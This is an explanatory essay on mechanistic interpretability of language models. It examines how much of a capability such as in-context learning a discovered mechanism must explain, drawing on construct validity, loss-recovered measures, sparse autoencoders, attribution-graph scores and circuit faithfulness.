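# How Much of a Capability a Mechanism Must Explain to Confirm That the Capability Is Real

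## Capabilities, mechanisms and what an explanation could confirm

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People mostly describe them by what they can do, saying that one model translates, another reasons, and nearly all learn from examples in a prompt. These descriptions are based on the models' outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which parts of a model produce a given behavior, and how. Researchers in the field often start from a named ability and look for the mechanism behind it, and they usually find one that accounts for only some of the behavior. This leaves open how much a mechanism must explain before it counts as evidence that the ability is real.

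In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or a task from the text in front of it, with no change to its stored parameters. For example, given a few English words with their French equivalents and then one more English word, the model produces the French for that word. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and copies what followed it. They described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

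In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with a rival, function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. They disabled heads of each kind in 12 models of between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, all small by today's standards. When they measured in-context learning as accuracy after ten worked examples, it depended mostly on the function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did about as much damage as disabling heads at random. Induction heads mattered more on an older measure, how much better a model predicts text late in a passage than text near the start, at least in models above 345 million parameters.

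So two mechanisms each explain part of what is called in-context learning, and which of them looks important depends on the measure used. One could conclude that this confirms in-context learning twice, that the name covers two different abilities, or that mechanisms have no bearing on an ability people defined by its outputs. More experiments of the same kind would probably not settle the disagreement, because it is about what people were claiming when they used the name.

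### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score, or logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would continue the text, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and larger as it falls further.

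Researchers who study one narrow behavior often use the logit difference, which is the model's score, or logit, for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives "France" a logit of 14 and "Spain" a logit of 9 as continuations of "Paris is the capital of". The probability of each continuation is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the logit difference of 5 makes "France" e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as "Spain".

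A transformer turns tokens into logits through a stack of layers. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and each layer updates the list by adding to those numbers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this step as hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ. Here hₗ is the representation after layer l, aₗ is what that layer's attention heads contribute, and fₗ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The models that Yin and Steinhardt tested have between 48 and 1,200 heads each.

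Because the network adds its layers' outputs together, an experimenter can ablate one head, removing its contribution while the rest of the network runs as before. Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average over their tasks. Setting the output to zero instead can push the later layers into states that did not occur in training, in which case some of the damage would come from the unfamiliar input.

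A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a behavior. Rai and colleagues give an example with two heads. A text contains "Mr Dursley", with "Dursley" split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off at "Mr D". The first head records at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". The second, an induction head, uses that record at the second "D" to find the position of "urs" and raise the logit of "urs".

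### Why a capability has to be inferred

Researchers infer in-context learning from observed results, such as a model giving the right answer on 70 of 100 prompts or having a lower loss on late tokens than on early ones. A capability construct is an ability that they attribute to the model to explain such results and to predict its performance on many other tasks. The idea comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

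Inferring a construct, such as a capability, from a score requires assumptions beyond the score itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where a measurement M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. A good score on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled images, supports a conclusion about new images from the same source if some ordinary sampling conditions hold. To conclude that a model is good at image classification in general, one has to add and defend further assumptions.

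A researcher could skip the inference and define in-context learning as accuracy after ten examples. Cronbach and Meehl considered defining hunger in a similar way, as the time since an animal last ate. A theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. If in-context learning were defined by a score, the two measures that Yin and Steinhardt compared would define two separate abilities. Computing its score would be enough to confirm each ability, but neither would support a prediction about any other task.

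### A place in a network of laws, or a cause

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the interlocking laws that tie it to other constructs and to things one can observe. Their example is a proposed test of proneness to anxiety, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Anxiety could explain that correlation, but so could academic ambition. Further results show that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The last finding counts against ambition and leaves anxiety as a plausible interpretation. Scientists can accept a construct if it leads to laws that observation confirms, or if it lets them predict the same observations from fewer laws. Even then, Cronbach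 and Meehl write, it is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

On this account, a mechanism can strengthen a construct but isn't required for one. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl regarded matching constructs to neuroanatomy or biochemistry as a minor part of the work. They did see value in intervention, and one of their cases is close to an ablation. The psychologist Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his maze test while their scores on ordinary verbal tests held up, and he argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planfulness.

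Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough. Taller people tend to weigh more, so a bathroom scale's readings correlate fairly well with height across a population, but the scale does not measure height. If we apply this definition to language models, mechanisms become central evidence, because a researcher who ablates a component varies something inside the model and observes the effect on the score.

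Cronbach and Meehl wanted to estimate the share of the variance in test scores that is due to the construct. They show how to put bounds on that share for a supposed test of creativity. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, then 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance is irrelevant. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for some creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound. The construct's share is then between 36% and 84%.

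Borsboom and colleagues' definition, in contrast, sets two conditions that a test either meets or fails. It does not require the attribute to be the only cause of the scores, so a mechanism with a modest effect could qualify. The difficulty is showing that the mechanism is the attribute. For example, removing an attention head that tracks line breaks might ruin a model's performance on ten-example prompts, but it would be odd to call that head the model's in-context learning.

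Which account suits language models is still debated. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) sides with Cronbach and Meehl. Borsboom had objected that few terms in psychology have enough known relations to determine what they refer to. Freiesleben answers that psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas running one more benchmark on the same model is easy, so the network of known relations can become much denser. He grants that interpretability could supply the real causes Borsboom asks for, but finds the results so far fragmentary and mostly about narrow topics such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

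He also rejects the intermediate view that a capability is just the behavior. One behavior does not cause another, so a capability of that kind could not cause the scores. This seems right, so anyone who wants to apply the causal account to models must identify something internal as the cause. His verdict on the evidence is fair for reasoning and theory of mind, his main concerns. The evidence is better for in-context learning, since researchers have found attention heads that affect it in many models.

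So far, most statistical work on capabilities has examined models' behavior without examining their internal mechanisms. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats capabilities as hidden factors behind observed scores, estimates them by factor analysis, and suggests intervening on the underlying circuits as a next step.

### Existence, unity and boundaries

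To vindicate a construct is to give good evidence that it refers to something real in the model. Someone who says that a mechanism vindicates a construct may be making any of three claims. The existence claim is that something inside the model produces the behavior. The unity claim is that a single thing produces it. The boundary claim is that this thing operates in all the cases the construct covers, and only in those.

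The claim that a mechanism exists is always true if read loosely, because everything a model does comes from its parameters. It becomes informative when researchers identify a part much smaller than the whole network and show that interfering with it harms the behavior more than interfering with other parts of the same size. Yin and Steinhardt ablated random heads to make this comparison. Function-vector heads meet this standard for the model's ability to answer after seeing worked examples, and induction heads meet it for the decrease in loss over the course of a passage.

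The unity claim needs evidence that the same parts produce the capability in different cases, and small models show how it can fail. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The training sequences came from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. All of the trained networks adapted their predictions to the sequence in front of them. With few chains in the training set, a network learned to recognize which chain a sequence came from and retrieve that chain's memorized transition probabilities. With many chains, it developed a kind of induction head and estimated the probabilities from what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence.

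Gibson and colleagues ablated one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They found four circuits of two kinds. Both kinds use context on chains from the training set, so a tester who used only those chains could easily have recorded a single ability. On a chain outside the training set, the memorizing network fails. These are toy networks with ten possible states, and a large model may not divide into the same kinds of circuit. Still, one description of behavior fitted two mechanisms in about the simplest network capable of both.

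Cronbach and Meehl describe a case from psychology in which a researcher named Lucas studied how people worked through a Navy aptitude test and found that it drew on two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. Whether an ability has to be unified to be real is a separate dispute.

To test the boundary claim, researchers need to examine tasks that the construct covers but where the mechanism is inactive, and tasks outside the construct where the mechanism is active. This requires some agreement about which tasks the construct covers, and there is little for in-context learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts any task in which the best predictor that sees the whole context beats the best predictor that sees only the current input and its position. This includes following instructions, playing a role, extending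 a time series, and even working out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". Learning from a few worked examples is a narrow special case under this definition.

Someone who accepts that definition will think function-vector heads explain a small part of in-context learning, while someone who means learning from worked examples may think they explain most of it. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem with defining aggressiveness. If one psychologist means open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not.

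### What "explains 60%" can mean

How much a mechanism explains can be measured as a share of an effect's size, of the cases, or of the network's internal computation. When Olsson and colleagues wrote of the "majority" of in-context learning, they meant the size of an effect, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They rated their evidence that induction heads contribute some of that drop separately from their evidence that the heads contribute most of it. For large models, the evidence for "most" was only correlational.

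An average effect can hide very different patterns across cases. Suppose that a model's logit difference is 5 on each of ten prompts, and that two candidate mechanisms, running alone, supply part of it:

| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference supplied | 3 on every prompt | 5 on six prompts, 0 on four |
| Share of the average effect | 60% | 60% |
| Prompts with the full difference | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
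| Prompts where the right answer still scores higher | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Mechanism A seems to contribute alongside other mechanisms on every prompt. It leaves the right answer about 20 times as probable as the wrong one (e³), down from 148. Mechanism B seems to explain the capability fully on some prompts and not at all on the others, which suggests that something else produces it there. The share of cases a mechanism handles also depends on what counts as handling a case. Mechanism A handles either none or all of them, depending on the definition.

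It is harder to quantify how much of the internal computation a mechanism explains. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes mechanistic work, in its narrow technical sense, as finding the causal mechanisms behind all or part of the change from input to output. Some researchers want an explanation of the complete path from input to output. By that standard, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, induction heads are only one component in the explanation of how a model continues "ABABA" with "B". One would also have to explain how the model recognizes the input as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier occurrences to predicting "B".

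Ablating the induction head could make the behavior collapse on every prompt. The head would then account for 100% of the behavior, both by effect and by cases, but the other steps in the algorithm would remain unexplained. Any percentage for those steps would differ depending on whether we counted heads, parameters or steps in the algorithm.

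## Loss recovered when parts of a network are removed or replaced

When researchers give a percentage for how much they have explained, it is often the loss recovered. They remove part of a network, replace it with a proposed explanation, and measure what fraction of the increase in loss caused by the removal goes away.

The measurement takes three runs over the same text, which should have played no part in building the explanation. The first run, with the model intact, gives the original loss. For the second, the researcher ablates the part in question, say one layer's output, and the loss rises. For the third, the researcher works out what the explanation predicts the part would have produced, inserts that prediction, and lets the later layers run on it. Then:

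loss recovered = (ablated loss − replacement loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

A replacement that works as well as the original part scores 100%, and one that is no better than the ablation scores 0%.

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, setting the layer's output to zero raises the loss to 10, and the replacement gives 2.4. The score is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2), or 95%. If the researcher instead ablates the layer by substituting its average output, and the loss rises only to 4.0, the same replacement scores (4.0 − 2.4)/(4.0 − 2.0), or 80%. The explanation is as good as before, because the loss with the replacement is still 2.4, which is 20% above the original.

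### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. In much current work, researchers therefore use a second network as the explanation. They train it to imitate part of the model while re-expressing the model's internal numbers in units that are easier to read.

A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations at one point in the model, the list of numbers that represents a token there. In *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, the two steps are f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Here x is the original list and f(x) is a much longer list of features, nearly all of which the function σ sets to zero. Ideally, each feature is active only for something a person can recognize, such as text about a particular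 city. The second step rebuilds the original list as x̂ from the few active features. Training penalizes bad reconstructions and large numbers of active features.

A transcoder has the same two steps as an autoencoder, but it takes a feed-forward network's input and predicts the network's output. It can therefore replace one of the model's operations, whereas an autoencoder only re-describes the model's state at one point. This makes transcoders more useful for tracing mechanisms.

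Neither kind of network is exact. The error term, e = x − x̂, is the part the features fail to rebuild, and leaving it out can worsen the model's predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that replacing the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model, with their reconstruction raised its perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose from 3.22 to 3.69. If zero ablation had given a loss of 10, the loss recovered would still have been 93%.

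Some of what sparse autoencoders miss appears to be structure that the model uses rather than random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that no such function can. In the layer of Gemma 9B that it tested, both parts contributed to the rise in loss roughly in proportion to their size.

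### Zero or average

The usual protocol is to set the removed activations to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, runs the model on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, first intact, then with one layer's activations set to zero, and then with those activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction.

Zero ablation is a very weak baseline when the autoencoder works on hₗ, the running representation of each token, because setting hₗ to zero erases what the network has computed about that token so far. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, so a zero-ablated loss of 10 is close to random guessing. Almost any replacement that preserves some information will score well against it. In the worked example, a replacement that raised the loss from 2.0 to 3.0 would score 87.5%.

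Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The zero baseline has survived partly out of habit. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used it to define loss recovered, and Arthur Conmy, one of the paper's researchers, later wrote online that they had kept it mostly for continuity with earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. He added that an average needs more explanation because one has to specify which text it comes from.

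The choice of replacement value can change which component looks responsible, as well as the size of the percentage. The small experiment *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* tested one attention head in Gemma-2-2B. Setting the head's output to zero cut the activity of a chosen feature by 57%, but replacing the output with its average raised that activity by 7%. The experimenter had already half-drafted a write-up of the head as the feature's source before running the second test. This was one head in one model, but relying on a single baseline can easily lead to this kind of mistake.

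McDougall and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting only how much the loss rises when they insert the autoencoder. This is cleaner, but a rise of 0.4 means little to most readers without a comparison.

### Lost performance as lost training

The loss after a replacement can be compared with the loss of a smaller model. Loss tends to fall as a power of model size, L = cN^−α, where N is the number of parameters. For one family of language models, the fitted exponent was α = 0.083. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If this irreducible loss is assumed to be zero, a loss r times as high corresponds to a model r^(1/α) times smaller. The replacement in the worked example recovered 95% of the loss and has r = 1.2. Since 1.2^(1/0.083) is about 9, it does about as well as a model with a ninth of the parameters. The replacement that recovered 87.5%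 does about as well as a model about 130 times smaller.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If 1.0 of the original loss of 2.0 were irreducible, the reducible part would have risen by 40%, and the same exponent would give a factor of 58 instead of 9. But refitting the curve to include the irreducible loss would also raise the exponent, which would lower the factor.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made a comparison of this kind for GPT-4. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations near the end of the network, then ran the model on its reconstructions. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against zero ablation, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. Both figures describe the same replacement at one layer, and a reader who saw only the second could easily think the explanation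 was nearly complete.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured the training-compute equivalent directly on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which was small enough for them to train themselves. They split the model's weights into simple pieces, about 205 of which matter for any given token, and found the point in the model's own training at which its loss had equaled that of the replacement. The original loss was 2.71. With all the pieces running, the loss was 2.72, which the model had reached after 82% of its training compute, so a rise of 0.01 was equivalent to losing almost a fifth of that compute. When they partly removed random selections of the pieces judged unimportant for each token, the loss was 2.84, equivalent to 27% of the training compute. With only the most important pieces left, it was 3.02, equivalent to 8%.

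The power law gives a more favorable estimate. A loss of 3.02 is 11% above 2.71, which at an exponent of 0.083 corresponds to a model with 27% of the parameters. Parameters and training compute are different quantities, so the two estimates need not agree, but the gap between them is a good reason to treat "nine times smaller" as a rough guide.

Bushnaq and colleagues think their 8% to 27% compares favorably with GPT-4's 10%, because they replaced the weights throughout the model while OpenAI replaced the activations at a single layer. They warn that the comparison assumes the two models used their training compute about equally well. The models differ so much in size that it is hard to conclude much from the comparison.

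Conmy objected that the conversion is demanding, since it requires facts about smaller models as well as the autoencoder, and saw it as a supplement to loss recovered, which seems reasonable. Another problem for studying capabilities is that equal loss doesn't mean equal abilities. A model disturbed by small errors at every token could have the same loss as a weaker model while keeping skills the weaker model never learned, or it could have lost skills the weaker model has.

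### Rare skills in an average

Suppose a model needs some skill on one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens is 0.5 with the skill and 8 without it. A replacement that destroyed the skill and changed nothing else would raise the average loss by 7.5/1,000, or 0.0075. With the losses of the worked example, it would score 99.9% against zero ablation and 99.6% against average ablation. Converting the loss to model size doesn't help much, because under the power law a model only about 4% smaller would have a loss of 2.0075.

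Autoencoders are likely to fail in this way. Training rewards them for reconstructing ordinary text with few features, so features for rare concepts improve the training objective very little. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies rare concepts as a weakness of the standard method. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposed training specialized autoencoders on text from one subject, so that its concepts are no longer rare in the training data.

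A good average is also easier to reach than it seems. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model's computation, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the head of its output distribution (the most probable continuations). Much of the remaining computation may serve less obvious predictions.

*Line of Sight* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on a model that takes both images and text. Their loss recovered was fairly competitive with that of autoencoders for text-only models. Replacing the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions at the image tokens alone slightly lowered its accuracy on questions about images. Replacing them at every token reduced accuracy to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

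Loss recovered is evidence about a particular capability only if the three losses are measured on text that calls for that capability. For in-context learning, that could mean the answers that follow worked examples, or tokens late in a passage. An explanation could recover 99% of the loss on average text and none on those tokens. An explanation of one narrow ability could also recover most of the loss on text that calls for it and almost none on average text. Researchers who study a circuit for a single behavior usually compute a related ratio, faithfulness, on prompts chosen to elicit that behavior.

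### High scores for poor explanations

Even on the right text, a replacement can score 100% without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input, but it would just be a list of the inputs. At the other extreme, replacing a layer with all of its own neurons would also give a perfect score. Researchers therefore report fidelity together with sparsity, the number of features active per token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, treats a good trade-off between the two as necessary but not sufficient.

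Loss recovered also does little to distinguish autoencoders near the top of its range. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.995 and one trained on 500 million scored 0.997. The gap was wider on an automated test of how interpretable the features were to people, where they scored 0.648 and 0.689. Both autoencoders had more than 1,700 features active per token, which is not very sparse and probably helped their scores.

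The features may also be partly accidents of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. In the largest pair, with about a million features each, only about 22,000 had a close counterpart in the other transcoder. If the features were working parts of the model, many more of them should have appeared in both transcoders.

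Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with a much simpler replacement, which keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and passes the result through a trained linear map. This replacement reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately but kept the model's final predictions closer to the original model's. They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture does not affect the model's behavior. Part of this advantage in predictions may come from the linear map, since they trained it partly to match the original model's predictions.

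A single replacement run can also make an explanation look better than it is. If two omitted parts push the output in opposite directions, removing both may leave the loss unchanged even though each affects the output. Bushnaq and colleagues checked for this by searching for the partial removals of supposedly unimportant parts that did the most harm. They measured harm by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities match and grows as they move apart. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They don't think an explanation has to survive an unlimited search, but theirs clearly fails under an extended one.

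### Replacement and completeness scores

The measures so far give one number for a whole body of text, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a method for explaining a model's output on a single prompt. The researchers replaced all the feed-forward networks of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders and left its attention layers unchanged. Each transcoder feature reads the representation at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. With the largest version, which had 10 million features, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it included only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

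Half is not enough to explain individual answers, so for each prompt they add the error term back at every layer and token position. The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly, so its loss recovered would be 100% by construction and therefore uninformative. They instead measure how much of the influence on the output travels through features and how much comes from the errors.

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors, and the possible output tokens. An edge's weight is the direct effect of one node on another. The completeness and replacement scores use the absolute values of these weights, scaled so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, averaged over nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output more. The replacement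 score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors.

The replacement score is much stricter than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. In a chain where every node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.9 raised to the number of steps, which is 0.59 after five steps.

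The published scores fit this picture:

| Replacement for the feed-forward networks | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues: a separate transcoder for each layer, one example prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Ameisen and colleagues: cross-layer transcoder, same prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *CLT-Forge* (2026): cross-layer transcoders, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
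| Zhuo and colleagues: cross-layer transcoder, Qwen3-8B-Base, average of 100 prompts | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The two transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues compared on this prompt have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores. In another of their examples, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the separate transcoders and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer one, so shorter paths could account for most of the gap in replacement scores.

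Shorter paths may be partly an artifact, however. Ameisen and colleagues found that, on a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer version did not. If this reinforcement does happen in the model, the graph with the better score is the less accurate one. Shabalin and Piotrowski have preliminary evidence from two other cross-layer transcoders that the cross-layer connections don't match the original model's computation.

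The newest figures are from November 2026. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and let the active features concentrate in the layers that were hardest to reconstruct. Compared with giving every layer the same allowance of active features, this raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, but completeness only from 0.894 to 0.902. Their transcoder still leaves an average of 27% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs unexplained, and the middle layers are the worst. The models and prompts differ from row to row in the table, so it doesn't show whether scores have improved since 2025. *CLT-Forge* has the highest scores, but on much smaller models.

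In a recent 8-billion-parameter model with a good transcoder, about 38% of the influence on an answer still starts from errors that nobody has interpreted. The remaining 62% is an upper limit on how much of the influence someone could interpret from the graph, because the score includes features whether or not anyone understands them.

The gap is larger for in-context learning. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed at the values they had on the prompt, so their graphs show what information the heads moved between tokens but not why the heads attended to those tokens. An induction head is distinguished by how it selects the tokens it attends to. Both scores take the attention weights as given, so a graph could be 100% complete and still leave out the most important part of the mechanism.

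## How much of a behavior a circuit reproduces on its own

Faithfulness applies the arithmetic of loss recovered to circuits. On prompts that call for the behavior, researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and compare the result with the intact model. A common version of the formula is:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behavior, usually as a logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 5 for the model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. Some researchers don't subtract the empty circuit's score and would report 4/5, or 80%.

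### Finding a circuit

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) describe the usual procedure for finding a circuit in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and its corrupted partner, "The key on the cabinet", calls for "is". They then run the model on the clean prompt but send the corrupted prompt's value along a single edge, which is a connection between two components. If the model's preference for "are" drops sharply, the edge is a candidate for the circuit. Ablating an edge with a value from another input is known as activation patching.

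GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing them one at a time is slow, and larger models have far more. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in the edge's value by the slope of the loss at the clean prompt. The estimate goes wrong when the slope is flat there but the loss changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues instead averaged the slope over five points between the two prompts, which gave more faithful circuits on many of their tasks.

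Researchers then keep some number of the highest-scoring edges and test them together. Each component receives clean signals along the circuit's edges and corrupted signals along all the others. Hanna and colleagues found that checking how far a circuit overlaps with one that people worked out by hand can't replace this test, because both versions of attribution patching overlapped heavily with the reference circuits even where one was clearly less faithful.

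### The indirect-object-identification circuit

Much of the debate about these scores goes back to one circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task is to name the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the right next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names. Over 100,000 of these prompts, the model's logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

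A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. They worked backward from the output with a method called path patching. They replaced only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination, using its value on a prompt with three unrelated names, and looked for a large change in the logit difference. They sorted the heads into seven groups:

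| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers (2) | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers (8) | Do the name movers' job if someone ablates the name movers |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
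| Induction heads | Provide the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| Previous-token heads | Record at that token that "John" came before it, which the induction heads need |

They also tested each name mover by simulating the head attending fully to a single name. That name was among the head's five most favored tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Induction heads are known for predicting the token that comes next, but in this circuit they pass later heads the position of the repeated name. So finding an active induction head does not establish that a model is continuing a pattern by copying.

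To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts built from the same template. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which name. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. They didn't subtract the baseline score of an empty circuit, but it should be close to zero here because the averages don't distinguish between the two names.

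The 87% comes from the 26 heads together with all the feed-forward networks, which Wang and colleagues left intact. Removing any single feed-forward network after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore depends on a large part of the network that it doesn't describe.

### Completeness and minimality

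A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one works. An explanation that names only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion of completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where F is the average logit difference, and C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model without K. In the example, the explanation fails this criterion because removing the named circuit leaves it with no heads, while the model still succeeds using the other circuit.

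There are too many sets of heads to test them all, so Wang and colleagues first tried random sets and whole groups of heads. The gaps were small. They then searched for sets with the largest gaps, building each set one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the original logit difference, which is coincidentally the same as the faithfulness score. They couldn't interpret most of the sets this search found.

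A circuit is minimal if, for each of its heads, removing that head changes the result once some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, which makes it more faithful than the full circuit, though less complete. The simpler circuit probably came closer partly because the full circuit includes heads that lower the logit difference.

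Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would make the model fail. The circuit works by detecting a repeated name, so adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding such a sentence reduced the logit difference to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead left the logit difference at 3.64. A successful prediction about new inputs is arguably better evidence that the mechanism is real than a few more points of faithfulness, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

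### Scores above 1 and below 0

Faithfulness can be negative or exceed 100% because components can work against each other, so it is not a share of a fixed total. Suppose that an empty circuit has a logit difference of 0 and the full model has a logit difference of 4, with some heads contributing +6 and others −2. A circuit with only the positive heads scores 6/4, or 150%, and one with only the negative heads scores −50%. Adding the negative heads to the first circuit would improve the explanation but lower the score to 100%.

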